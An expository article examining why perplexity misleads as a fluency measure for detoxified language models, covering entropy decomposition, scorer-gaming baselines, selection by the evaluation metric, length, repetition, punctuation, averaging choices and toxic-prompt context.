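| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
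| Top-64 IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 had a better (lower) perplexity than every trained generator except CoBit-M. Several other list lengths scored even lower, between 4.7 and 7.1, which is far below real text, while their unigram entropy stayed within the range of the trained models. On a corpus of short news texts, a 64-token list scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

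Researchers who work on diffusion models often report unigram entropy beside perplexity to guard against repetitive text. It measures how evenly the tokens within one text are distributed:

$$H_{\mathrm{uni}} = -\sum_{w}\hat p(w)\log \hat p(w)$$

where $\hat p(w)$ is the share of the text's tokens that are $w$. A list of 400 different tokens gets a value close to $\log 400$, or 5.99, which is higher than that of real prose. The program prints the same list every time, so the entropy that enters perplexity, $H(G)$, is zero. Unigram entropy contains no information about differences between texts.

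Franca and Tong also tried position-wise entropy, which compares the first tokens of all the texts, then the second tokens, and so on. It is correctly zero for Periodic-400, but it cannot detect that Mirror copies itself, because each position still varies from text to text. When they divided perplexity by the exponential of this entropy, Mirror scored better than every trained diffusion model.

All four programs scored poorly on distributional metrics, which compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts. MAUVE, for example, uses a language model to convert each text into numerical features, groups similar texts into clusters, and checks whether human and generated texts fall into the same clusters in similar proportions. A score of 1 means a close match. None of the programs scored above 0.010, while every trained generator scored at least 0.307.

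Another of their measures uses data compression. They fitted one compressor to human text and another to a model's text, then measured how many extra bits each used to encode the other's material. More extra bits for the model's text suggest that it is unrealistic, and more for human text suggest that the model's text is narrow. For a diffusion model called ELF-M, the human-text compressor used only 0.050 extra bits per byte on the model's output, while the model-text compressor used 0.181 on human writing. The output was realistic but covered only part of what people write, as one would expect from a model that has become bland.

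Pairwise judging penalised nonsense but missed a lack of variety. Three of the four language models used as judges ranked all the programs below every trained generator, while the fourth picked no winner in 93% of comparisons. Yet Nemotron, the most decisive judge, ranked CoBit-M third among the twelve trained generators, even though CoBit-M came last on the distributional metrics. CoBit-M's texts also closely resemble one another, as shown by its high Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between texts.

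Among the trained generators alone, output perplexity ranked the models much as Nemotron did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Including the four programs lowered the correlation to 0.46. Perplexity can therefore be a good guide to how well individual texts read when no generator is exploiting the scorer. It was still a poor guide to whether a model's texts, taken together, resembled human writing.

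Only part of this applies to safety-tuned models. Franca and Tong studied diffusion models that write long texts without a prompt. A detoxified GPT-2 does not print word lists, and a 400-token cycle cannot repeat within a 20-token continuation, so the figure of 19.6 does not estimate the error in a detoxification study. The decomposition still applies. So does the point about judging texts one at a time, because a tuned model can produce continuations that are each acceptable but all alike.

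Researchers can measure an ordinary language model's entropy directly, because the model computes the probability of each token as it writes. This is harder for a diffusion model, which cannot readily compute the probability of a text it has written, and 1,024 samples are far too few to estimate the entropy of long texts from the texts alone.

### Does safety tuning narrow what a model writes?

Recent studies find that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often reduces variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers can make a model repeat the same few meanings even when other answers would be equally valid. The difference in variety between base and post-trained models can widen with size, because variety increases more in base models than in their post-trained versions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026)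 also describes aligned models as favouring a narrow set of responses over the range of plausible ones.

Both papers study post-training in general, which teaches far more than avoiding toxic text. The evidence from detoxification itself is more mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, diversity fell for four models and rose very slightly for two. Adding annotations to the training data can also largely prevent the loss of diversity, as *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* showed on four diversity benchmarks.

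Some narrowing is the purpose of detoxification, since the tuned model should stop writing certain things. But this accounts for very little. Suppose a share $t$ of the base model's continuations is toxic, and an ideal tuned model drops those and writes the others in the same proportions as before. If toxic and harmless continuations are equally varied, the entropy of a whole continuation falls by

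$$-t\log_2 t-(1-t)\log_2(1-t)$$

bits, which is never more than one bit, or 0.69 nats. The fall in entropy that *TRACE Back from the Future* reported for DPO was more than ten times as large, whether the unit was bits or nats. Most of the lost variety was probably in harmless text.

Stock refusals would be an extreme form of narrowing. Suppose a chat model answers every provocative prompt with the same ten-token apology. If the scorer gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.8, the perplexity is about 2.4. A real scorer would give other values, but the rest of a stock phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. The model would appear exceptionally fluent on those prompts even though it only repeats one sentence.

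### A claim of better fluency

*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) presents UDDIA, a detoxification method that scored better than the unmodified GPT-2 Large it started from. At every token the model generates, UDDIA uses a toxicity classifier to guide a small adjustment to some of the parameters in the model's upper layers.

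On the 10,000 prompts of the DExperts protocol, UDDIA lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52.0% to 18.9% and lowered output perplexity from 25.45 to 22.64. Yang and colleagues described UDDIA as the first method to improve fluency and reduce toxicity at the same time. They suggested that the classifier might be steering the model towards sentences that are more natural as well as less toxic.

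The way UDDIA selects its outputs explains the score better. After generating a continuation, UDDIA computes its perplexity under the original GPT-2. If the perplexity is above a threshold (30 in this experiment), it generates the continuation again with fewer layers adjusted. It tries up to six times and keeps the continuation with the lowest perplexity. The final evaluation uses perplexity under GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, so UDDIA selects its outputs by nearly the same measure used to evaluate them.

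In Yang and colleagues' own test on a smaller set of 1,000 prompts, perplexity was 22.40 with the rewriting step and 47.08 without it, while toxicity barely differed. The text therefore became more predictable because of this selection, not the classifier's adjustments. Whether UDDIA beats the original model on perplexity also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 40 instead of 30, its perplexity on the full set was 26.92, slightly worse than GPT-2's.

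The untouched GPT-2 could not rewrite its continuations. Suppose half of them had a perplexity of 15 and half had 36, for a mean of 25.5. With the same threshold of 30 and six attempts, nearly every prompt would end up with a continuation at 15, and the mean would fall to about 15.3 without any change to the model's parameters. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both models.

Human raters found no gain in fluency. Three annotators scored 200 continuations from each system on a scale from 1 to 5, giving UDDIA an average of 3.77 and GPT-2 an average of 3.86. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues describe the two as roughly equal. They acknowledge that perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality, and report a correlation of 0.41 between it and the human scores for individual sentences. At that correlation, perplexity accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings.

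Perplexity on fixed text moved sharply in the other direction, rising on WikiText-2 from 22.79 for GPT-2 Large to 1,580 for the adjusted model. The rewriting step cannot operate on text that people have already written, so this figure reflects only the adjustments at full strength and overstates the damage in the complete system. It does show that the adjustments can make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

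The largest apparent gain is also the most doubtful. On 2,019 prompts in African American English, UDDIA lowered perplexity from 60.22 to 28.22, which Yang and colleagues present as better fluency. They attribute the high starting perplexity on such prompts to the dialect's scarcity in training data. If so, a threshold near 30 would reject many natural continuations in that dialect and accept ones closer to standard English. The results do not show whether the continuations shifted toward standard English, but such a shift would produce the same improvement in the score.

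The human ratings support the more modest claim that UDDIA removed much of the toxicity with little loss of fluency. They cannot show whether its continuations also became more alike. Yang and colleagues gave no diversity score for the detoxification experiment. They computed MAUVE only in a separate gender-bias experiment, which used a version of UDDIA without the rewriting step.

### Do diversity scores solve the problem?

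Most detoxification papers report diversity alongside perplexity, usually as Dist-n. Dist-n is a reasonable safeguard, and a better one than unigram entropy, because it pools the continuations of a prompt, so it would drop sharply if a model gave the same continuation 25 times. It also showed that some of the low perplexities in *Goodtriever* and *UniDetox* came from repetitive text.

But Dist-n counts word sequences without measuring their meaning. "He was a kind man", "she seemed a gentle woman" and "they were nice people" share no pair of adjacent words, although all three say much the same thing. A tuned model could replace every quarrel with a compliment and still have a high Dist-n. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes this kind of semantic collapse. Scores for a single prompt also don't show whether the model gives similar continuations to many different prompts.

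Training that improves one diversity score can worsen another. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) tested a version of GPT-2 that had been trained further to avoid repetition. When the model output the most probable token at every step, the share of repeated four-token sequences within its texts was only 0.004, compared with 0.584 for the standard version. But its Self-BLEU was higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.65, which means that its texts resembled one another more.

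Readers also cannot use a diversity score to correct perplexity for lost entropy. They cannot tell from the drop in Aya-23's Dist-2, for example, how many nats of entropy the model lost. Higher diversity is not always better either, since random words would score very well. The two scores are easiest to interpret when perplexity falls and diversity holds steady or rises. If both fall, the text may have improved or merely become blander.

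### Telling improvement from blandness

For an ordinary language model, the most direct check is to measure both terms of the decomposition. As the model generates text, the software records the probability of each sampled token, after any nucleus cut-off. The average negative log-probability of a whole continuation estimates $H(G)$. Subtracting it from the scorer's average for the same continuations gives the divergence. In the earlier example, this would show the 0.3-nat loss of entropy and the 0.2-nat rise in divergence behind the 10% improvement. The calculation needs adjusting for a system such as UDDIA, because rewriting and selection change the probability that a given text becomes the final output.

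As a second check, researchers can give the base model the same advantage by lowering its temperature until its entropy matches the tuned model's, and then compare perplexities. If the base model's score is just as low, the tuned model's lower perplexity came only from writing less varied text. If the tuned model still scores lower, it is closer to the scorer. Zhang and colleagues compared sampling methods at equal entropy for this reason.

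Pynadath and colleagues recommend a fuller version that plots perplexity against entropy over a range of temperatures. Even the full curves do not always produce a single winner. In their test, one diffusion model was best at the entropy of human text, and another was best at the perplexity of human text. They also use unigram entropy, which the word list defeats, but measured entropy avoids that weakness for ordinary language models.

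Human text provides a reference that does not depend on either model. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from real sentences, so researchers can score the harmless original endings with the same scorer. A drop in the tuned model's perplexity towards the human value is better evidence of improvement than a drop far below it. MAUVE can compare the full set of model endings with the full set of human ones. For detoxification, the human set should exclude toxic text, or the metric will penalise the intended change.

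MAUVE scores also depend on the set-up. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that one dropped from fourth place to eighth as the number grew. Changing the model that converts texts into numerical features moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

People can judge variety directly if they see several continuations of a prompt together. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that raters tend to call a varied set uniform when its quality is poor. To counter this, it asked raters about quality first and then told them to ignore quality when they judged diversity. Raters also struggled with more than ten responses at once, so a study with 25 continuations per prompt would have to show them a sample.

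## How do length, repetition, punctuation and averaging change the score?

Perplexity also changes with features of a text that have little to do with its quality. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), Wang, Deng and colleagues tested length, repetition and punctuation. They ran GPT-2 Large over 2,786 texts from WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia articles that editors have rated as good or featured. They reasoned that these texts should all score about the same if perplexity measured quality.

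### Short texts

Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000. Longer texts scored lower, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

Some of this is due to the kind of text that is short. WikiText-2 includes section headings with their markup, so the heading "= = = Loans to Peterborough and Molde = = =" counted as high-quality writing and scored 295.6. Cutting a passage in two tests the effect of length more fairly because the words stay the same. Two sentences about the Great Fire of Rome scored 62.8 and 65.7 separately, but 31.9 together.

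Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, mainly because a model has little context for predicting the first tokens, and those tokens make up more of a short text. Fifty words later, the subject, the style and many of the names have already appeared, which makes the next tokens easier to predict. In a Hugging Face example, GPT-2 Large's perplexity on the same text fell from 19.44 to 16.44 when it could see more of the preceding words. *RSQ* (2025), a study of model compression, also found lower perplexity with longer contexts in three models. The gaps between compression methods stayed about the same, so comparisons can remain valid if everyone uses the same settings.

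Perplexity also varies more by chance in short texts. Suppose the negative log-probability of a single token has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, and tokens vary independently. The average over 20 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.56 nats, and a change of that size multiplies or divides a text's perplexity by 1.75. Over 100 tokens, the factor is 1.28. Taking the exponential stretches high values more than low ones, so this noise also raises the mean perplexity. If the averages follow a bell curve, the increase is about 17% at 20 tokens and 3% at 100.

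A 20-token continuation has an advantage over an isolated sentence because the prompt gives context for its first words. But 20 tokens is usually a maximum, so a model can stop sooner. If tuning made a model stop after eight tokens, mean perplexity would rise by about 26% under the same assumptions, even if each token were as predictable as before.

Tuning can change output length. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found higher perplexity in models trained to follow instructions and attributed it partly to their shorter outputs. "What is the sound of the carrot?" was the shortest of the well-formed examples mentioned earlier and had the highest perplexity, 50.31.

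### Repeated text

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues imitated this fault by copying the last few tokens of each text onto its end.

| Added to the end | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, three times | 88 | 25% |
| Last token, nine times | 36 | 0.5% |
| Last five tokens, once | 50 | 39% |
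| Last ten tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |

Doubling a single token raised perplexity in most texts, so the score can help detect brief repetition. Longer repetition lowered perplexity almost every time. Language models learn to copy from context, so once a phrase starts to repeat, the most likely next token is the one that came next before. The copied tokens add very little to the total surprise but still count towards the length, which lowers the average.

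The drop in mean perplexity from 412 to 36 exaggerates the effect on a typical text. If the scorer predicted the ten copied tokens perfectly, the perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens would change from $P$ to $P^{\,n/(n+10)}$. A ten-token heading would go from 10,000 to 100, while a 100-token passage would go from 20 to about 15. Short texts with extreme scores can therefore account for much of the drop.

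Even a 20-token continuation is long enough to repeat itself, which can lower its perplexity. If a five-token phrase appears four times, with an average surprise of 3 nats per token the first time and 0.3 after that, the perplexity is about 2.7. A continuation that averages 3 nats throughout has a perplexity of about 20.

Wang and colleagues altered human text and scored it with a 2019 model. They did not compare a base model with a tuned one, so their figures can't be used to correct a detoxification result. Later studies have found the same repetition problem in model-written text and with newer scorers.

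*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time, and that often break down after some minutes. Of eight transcript excerpts in the paper, the four readable ones had perplexities between 30.5 and 47.6 under Llama 3.1 8B, while the four made of fragments such as "a a a a a" had perplexities between 3.1 and 4.2. GPT-2 Large and Mistral 7B also gave all the gibberish lower (better) scores. The excerpts were chosen to make the point, but across 2,750 one-minute stretches of speech, the scores for readable speech and gibberish overlapped so much that no perplexity threshold could separate them.

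In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared perplexity with coherence ratings. They altered the internal activations of four language models to make them write about subjects such as yoga or coffee, and generated 30 tokens per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B rated how grammatical, consistent and relevant each output was. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the text.

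The same Llama model computed the perplexities, which did not track coherence. At the highest strengths, the interventions produced loops such as "initially initially initially". Bhalla and colleagues suspect that these loops got low perplexities, and they did not treat the perplexity results as meaningful. A weak scoring model is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since the same model gave sensible ratings when asked for a judgement. The mismatch may be smaller for ordinary safety fine-tuning, because many of these interventions were much cruder.

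Loops do occur after some safety training. Unlearning, for example, trains a model to lose a particular behaviour, such as answering harmful requests. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) reports that the resulting models frequently output a single character over and over. When the repeated character makes up more than 80% of the text, the paper's tables show "NM" ("not meaningful") instead of a perplexity. *WPN* (2024), another unlearning study, notes that repeated spaces or line breaks can have a perplexity close to 1, and manually sets the perplexity of such outputs to 500.

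### The last punctuation mark

When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from each text, a change few readers would care about, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. The mean started at 169 rather than 412 because this test used a different selection of texts.

It is tempting to say that the scorer did not expect the text to end there. But the formula in the study covers only the tokens that are present, and assigns no probability to the text ending. Removing the mark simply takes one term out of the average. If a text has $n$ tokens with an average negative log-probability of $m$, and the last one has $s$, removing that token multiplies perplexity by

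$$\exp\left(\frac{m-s}{n-1}\right)$$

Removing a full stop often raises perplexity, because the full stop is easier to predict than the words before it. If a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 100 and its full stop has a probability of 0.5, removing the full stop raises the perplexity by 54%. In a 100-token text with the same perplexity, the increase is only 4%.

Removing the full stop can also lower the score. "To use absolutely no word that does not contribute to the presentation ." went from 140.1 to 106.6 without it. The scorer must have assigned that full stop a probability of only about 0.0003, perhaps because WikiText-2 puts a space before full stops and ordinary text does not.

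Most 20-token continuations from both the base and tuned models reach the limit mid-sentence, so they have no final punctuation mark to lose. An ending can raise the perplexity only if the software also scores the special token that marks the end of a text.

Punctuation within the continuation still affects the score, and tuning may change that punctuation. Li and colleagues show English and Spanish examples in which the tuned mGPT closes a quotation and attributes it to a speaker, as a news report would. The average includes the quotation marks, commas and "she said", and the scorer may assign these higher or lower probability than the words they replace.

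### Which average?

Researchers must then combine thousands of scores into one. Let continuation $i$ have $n_i$ tokens and an average negative log-probability of $\ell_i$, so that its perplexity is $e^{\ell_i}$. For $K$ continuations, three common summaries are

$$\text{mean perplexity:}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{\ell_i}$$

$$\text{equal weight per text:}\quad \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \ell_i\right)$$

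$$\text{equal weight per token:}\quad \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ell_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

One way to combine scores from several texts is to average the logarithms of their perplexities and then take the exponential. The average can weight every text equally or every token equally, and the two results agree if all the texts have the same length. The plain mean of the perplexities is never lower than the version that weights every text equally, and a few extreme texts can push it far higher. Li and colleagues used the median instead.

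There is no standard way to average perplexity across texts. Two papers from October 2026 score diffusion models' text with GPT-2 Large, but *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) reports the mean perplexity, while *RangeSWA* (2026) weights by token. A widely used tool from Hugging Face also averages perplexities. In an example from its documentation, the mean for "lorem ipsum", "Happy Birthday!" and "Bienvenue" is 647, though "lorem ipsum" scores only 32.

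Mean perplexity can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' repetition test, repeating the last token once lowered the mean from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose in 70% of the texts. The original scores had a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few huge values largely determined the mean.

The median avoids this problem but creates another. In the invented example below, each model writes ten continuations. The last column weights each text equally, which here is the same as weighting each token equally.

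| Model | Perplexities | Mean | Median | From average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ten at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tuned, one garbled output | Nine at 16, one at 300 | 44.4 | 16 | 21.4 |
| Tuned, four garbled outputs | Six at 16, four at 300 | 129.6 | 16 | 51.7 |
| Tuned, four loops | Six at 16, four at 2 | 10.4 | 16 | 7.0 |

Every tuned version looks better than the base model by the median, but the versions with garbled outputs look much worse by the mean. The median stays at 16 as the number of garbled outputs grows from one to four, and it would not change until half of the outputs were garbled.

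The mean also doesn't reliably detect broken outputs. It rises when outputs are garbled and falls when they are loops, so the version with four loops gets the best mean in the table. Replacing a loop's score with 500, as in *WPN*, avoids rewarding loops but makes the mean depend on an arbitrary number. If one output in ten gets the 500, this alone adds 50 to the mean.

The choice of average matters less for long texts of equal length. Under the earlier assumptions about chance variation between tokens, the mean perplexity of 200-token texts would be about 1.6% above the median, compared with 17% for 20-token texts.

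For detoxification studies, averaging the logarithms is best justified because that average, unlike the mean of perplexities or the median, can be split into entropy and divergence.

### What a controlled comparison can fix

The usual protocol already guards against some of these effects. If the base and tuned models both write exactly 20 tokens, neither gains from length. Identical sampling settings rule out a difference in temperature. Using the same prompts also lets researchers compare the two models prompt by prompt:

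$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\ell_i^{\text{tuned}}-\ell_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right)$$

This gives the typical factor by which perplexity changed, and much of the variation between easy and hard prompts cancels out. The wide spread of scores on Wikipedia is therefore not by itself a reason to reject this kind of comparison.

These controls cannot remove effects of the tuning itself. Under the same settings, a tuned model may still stop earlier, repeat itself more or punctuate differently. Researchers can reduce the length problem by cutting the longer continuation in each pair to the length of the shorter one before scoring. They can find loops by counting repeated word sequences. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, for example, flags a stretch of 32 words if at least 30% of its four-word sequences are repeats.

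Researchers also need to look at both ends of the distribution. Suppose the base model scores 20 on each of two prompts, and the tuned model answers one with a loop that scores 2 and the other with garbled text that scores 200. One perplexity has fallen by a factor of ten and the other has risen by the same factor, so the formula above gives exactly 1, meaning no change, even though both continuations are broken.

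## Does a safe continuation of a toxic prompt look like damage?

The scorer computes perplexity given the prompt, and after an opening full of insults, another insult is usually more predictable than a polite remark or a change of subject. A model tuned to avoid insults may therefore get a higher perplexity than its base model on such prompts, even if it writes just as well. This error can occur even when both models are given the same prompts.

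Suppose that, for some prompts, toxic continuations have a perplexity of 15 and non-toxic ones have a perplexity of 24. The base model writes each kind half the time, so the geometric mean of its perplexity is $\sqrt{15\times 24}$, or about 19. The tuned model writes only non-toxic continuations, so its mean is 24. That is 26% higher, even though its non-toxic continuations are exactly as good as the base model's.

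The size of this effect depends on how much toxic text the base model wrote. If toxic continuations have perplexity $T$ and non-toxic ones $N$, and tuning lowers the toxic share from $t$ to $t'$, perplexity is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{N}{T}\right)^{t-t'}$$

If the base model were toxic only 10% of the time, the same scores of 15 and 24 would give a rise of about 5%.

The scorer also gives bland text lower perplexity, which works in the opposite direction. If tuning made the harmless continuations more repetitive, and their perplexity fell from 24 to 19, the overall score would stay at 19 and would not show that the writing had got worse. If their perplexity fell to 16, the tuned model would seem to have improved. No fixed correction will work, because either effect can be larger.

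### The explanation for the learning-rate trade-off

Li and colleagues suspected that toxic context caused mGPT's higher perplexity at higher learning rates. This is plausible, since around 40% of their prompts contain toxic words, but they did not test it.

One of their examples shows why a test is needed. The prompt is a threat to kill gay people. The base model continues the threat, while the tuned model writes "we're going to come together and say what we want". The scorer probably gives the tuned model's continuation a lower probability, but a human reader would also notice that it hardly follows from the prompt.

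The reported toxicity figures also limit how much of the rise this explanation can account for. Before tuning, mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 46.8% of prompts, but the share of continuations that were toxic was much lower. It can have been at most 24%, because a continuation counts as toxic at a score of 0.5 or above and the average score was 0.121.

If toxic continuations have a perplexity of 15 and non-toxic ones 24, removing that many toxic continuations would raise the score by about 12%, but Li and colleagues observed a 26% rise. Non-toxic continuations would need about 2.6 times the perplexity of toxic ones to account for the whole rise. This is a rough estimate because the study reports medians and mildly hostile text below the 0.5 threshold may also fit the prompts well. Still, the toxic context probably explains only part of the rise.

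### High perplexity, good human ratings

*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) reports a case in which perplexity and human raters disagreed. Its method, ADLM, adds a trained block to GPT-2 that computes two sets of scores for the next token, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. It then suppresses tokens that score higher in the toxic set. ADLM reduced the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 88% to 12%, while the share with DExperts was 32%.

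The paper lists a perplexity of 59.13 for GPT-2, 95.58 for DExperts and 159.66 for ADLM, which puts ADLM 67% above DExperts and 170% above GPT-2. The paper's text instead states that ADLM's perplexity is 109% higher than that of DExperts. But the table that contains the 109% also lists a 53% increase for DExperts itself, so both percentages must be relative to GPT-2.

According to the table's caption, those two percentages cover only non-toxic continuations of toxic prompts. If Kwak and colleagues also limited GPT-2's continuations to non-toxic ones, they removed the effect of toxic context and most of the rise remained (109% instead of 170% for ADLM, and 53% instead of 62% for DExperts). But the caption could also describe cases where GPT-2 wrote something toxic and the detoxified model did not, in which case the comparison would include the full effect.

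The human study used 20 prompts drawn at random from a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, with one continuation of each prompt from ADLM, DExperts and GeDi, for a total of 60 texts. Forty-five people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and a school, rated toxicity, grammar, topic coherence and overall fluency from 1 to 5. Raters judged ADLM the least toxic and scored its grammar (3.60) and fluency (3.39) significantly higher than those of the other two methods. Its coherence score was 3.00, and coherence did not differ significantly between the methods.

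The raters preferred ADLM's sentences to DExperts', although DExperts had much lower perplexity. This is good evidence against using perplexity to rank these two methods on fluency. It does not show that ADLM preserved GPT-2's fluency, because the raters saw no GPT-2 continuations. Twenty prompts is also a small sample, and having many raters does not make it more representative.

Kwak and colleagues attribute most of the extra perplexity to incoherent text that the model writes to avoid toxicity when given toxic prompts. They argue that this need not mean lower quality, but acknowledge that it reduces fluency compared with the original model. Incoherence makes text worse for readers even when the grammar is good, so ADLM is not a clear example of perplexity rising without harm.

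An experiment by Liu and colleagues on emotional tone is better evidence that a harmless change of direction can raise perplexity. They used DExperts to write positive continuations of prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. Human raters, who saw 30 such prompts, found these continuations more fluent and more relevant than GPT-2's own. Yet perplexity was 45.83 for positive steering, compared with 29.28 for GPT-2. The perplexity result also includes neutral prompts, so it doesn't cover quite the same texts as the human ratings.

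### Perplexity also rises on non-toxic prompts

Toxic context does not seem to be the whole cause, because the 27% rise in perplexity that Liu and colleagues found for DExperts occurred on non-toxic prompts. When they varied the strength of the method on 1,000 of these prompts, stronger steering again lowered toxicity and raised perplexity. Li and colleagues had attributed the same kind of trade-off to their toxic prompts.

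Harmless prompts can still lead to toxic continuations, so the effect does not vanish completely, but it is far too small to explain the result. Even if the scorer had predicted every toxic token with certainty, removing toxic continuations would have raised the mean from 25.45 to 32.41 only if they made up 22% of GPT-2's output. Only 52% of the prompts produced any toxic text in 25 attempts, so those prompts would have had to produce it more than 40% of the time.

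In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran seven detoxification methods on GPT-2 Large, separating 5,000 toxic prompts from 5,000 non-toxic ones, and scored the output with a slightly larger model of the same family. Their own method shifts GPT-2's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. Self-Detoxify also changes activations, while DisCup trains a prompt that steers the model.

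| Method | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Rise | Perplexity, non-toxic prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 29.6 | – | 24.9 | – |
| *DESTEIN* | 41.0 | 39% | 34.6 | 39% |
| Self-Detoxify | 42.2 | 43% | 39.2 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic web text | 51.0 | 72% | 42.9 | 72% |
| DisCup | 51.9 | 75% | 44.7 | 79% |
| *Goodtriever* | 52.2 | 76% | 37.7 | 51% |
| DExperts | 81.9 | 177% | 67.0 | 169% |
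| GeDi | 63.7 | 115% | 25.5 | 2% |

For most methods, perplexity rose about as much on non-toxic prompts as on toxic ones. For the fine-tuned model, the closest in the table to safety fine-tuning, it rose by 72% on both. *Goodtriever* had a noticeably larger rise on toxic prompts, so toxic context may have contributed there. The two rises were also nearly equal when *DESTEIN* was applied to larger models. Perplexity rose by 65% on toxic prompts and 64% on non-toxic ones for LLaMA2-7B, and by 27% and 26% for MPT-7B.

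The perplexity of 25.5 reported for GeDi on non-toxic prompts is probably a mistake, though it would make GeDi an exception, with almost no rise. The same paper gives GeDi an overall perplexity of 67.6, but the mean of its figures for toxic and non-toxic prompts, 63.7 and 25.5, is only 44.6. For the unchanged model and every other method except DisCup, the overall figure is the mean of the two. Liu and colleagues had also measured 60.03 for GeDi on non-toxic prompts.

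*DESTEIN* considers a rise in perplexity reasonable on toxic prompts, because the style of the text has to change, but undesirable on non-toxic prompts. It attributes its method's rise to applying the same adjustment to every prompt, and suggests using a toxicity classifier to decide when the adjustment is needed.

Neutral prompts remove the toxic context but cannot rule out other changes of subject. In the experiment on tone, Liu and colleagues also generated text directly from models they had fine-tuned on film reviews. These models tended to turn every continuation towards films, and their perplexity was about 64. A safety-tuned model could drift towards the subjects of its training data in the same way. Results on neutral prompts also cannot show whether a model produces broken text when given a toxic prompt.

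### Other ways to control for a change of subject

Another option is to keep the toxic prompts but compare only the non-toxic continuations of both models. In the invented example, this would correctly give 24 for each. The comparison must be within each prompt, because the base model's non-toxic continuations come mostly from the milder prompts. This excludes prompts for which the base model wrote no non-toxic continuations, and those may be the ones where a safe continuation has to depart most from the prompt. The method also depends on the toxicity classifier and does not correct for blandness.

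Researchers can also score each continuation $y$ with and without its prompt $x$. The difference

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$$

measures how much the prompt helps to predict the continuation. If tuning lowers this difference but leaves $\log p(y)$ unchanged, the text is as predictable as before on its own but fits the prompt less well. Using only the score without the prompt would hide irrelevant text. One of Kwak and colleagues' examples begins by promising unbelievable stories every Monday, and ADLM continues with public education and interest in electronic technologies. That may look fine on its own, but it is a poor continuation.

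The position of the surprising tokens can also help distinguish a change of subject from damage. If a model changes the subject and then writes normally, most of the extra surprise should fall on the first few tokens, since the later ones have the new subject as context. Garbled text should remain surprising throughout. This is only a rough guide, because the original prompt still affects the scorer's predictions at every step.

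The harmless human endings that can help to detect blandness would also show what perplexity to expect after a toxic opening. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found 455 entries in RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score above 0.875 for the prompt and below 0.05 for the original ending, but used them to fine-tune models rather than to check perplexity. If the human endings had a perplexity of 24, a score of 24 for a tuned model would be no cause for concern, while a score of 40 would suggest a problem. The match would not have to be exact, because the original writers were finishing their own thoughts, often with names and details that a model could not know, and a scorer trained on web pages may have seen some of the sentences before.

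Researchers can also change the prompt itself. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) replaced the toxic parts of prompts with a placeholder before several models continued them. The continuations became less toxic and higher in quality. The researchers then trained models to rewrite the toxic parts of a prompt and continue from the cleaned version. For GPT-2 XL, this lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 31.1% to 5.5% and perplexity from 41.29 to 30.38.

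Perplexity would fall like this if the conflict with toxic prompts had been raising it, but most of the fall probably has another cause. The paper describes the test set as 9,000 toxic and 1,000 safe prompts, yet its overall toxicity rates are consistent only with nine-tenths of the prompts being non-toxic, so most prompts had little toxicity to clean up. Blander writing could also have lowered perplexity, and the comparison is fair only if the scorer received the same version of the prompt for both models.

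Tang and colleagues found a similar problem with semantic similarity, which measures how close a continuation is in meaning to its prompt. Toxic continuations of toxic prompts score higher than safe ones because they resemble the prompt more. Adding a similarity score to perplexity would therefore penalise the tuned model a second time for the same change of subject.

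## How much does the result depend on the scoring model?

A scorer gives higher probability to text that resembles its training text in subject, spelling and style. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its training data doesn't contain the name "Covid-19". It will usually give a fluent sentence about the pandemic a higher perplexity than a similar model trained two years later would. In the earlier decomposition, changing the scorer changes the divergence but not the entropy of the outputs.

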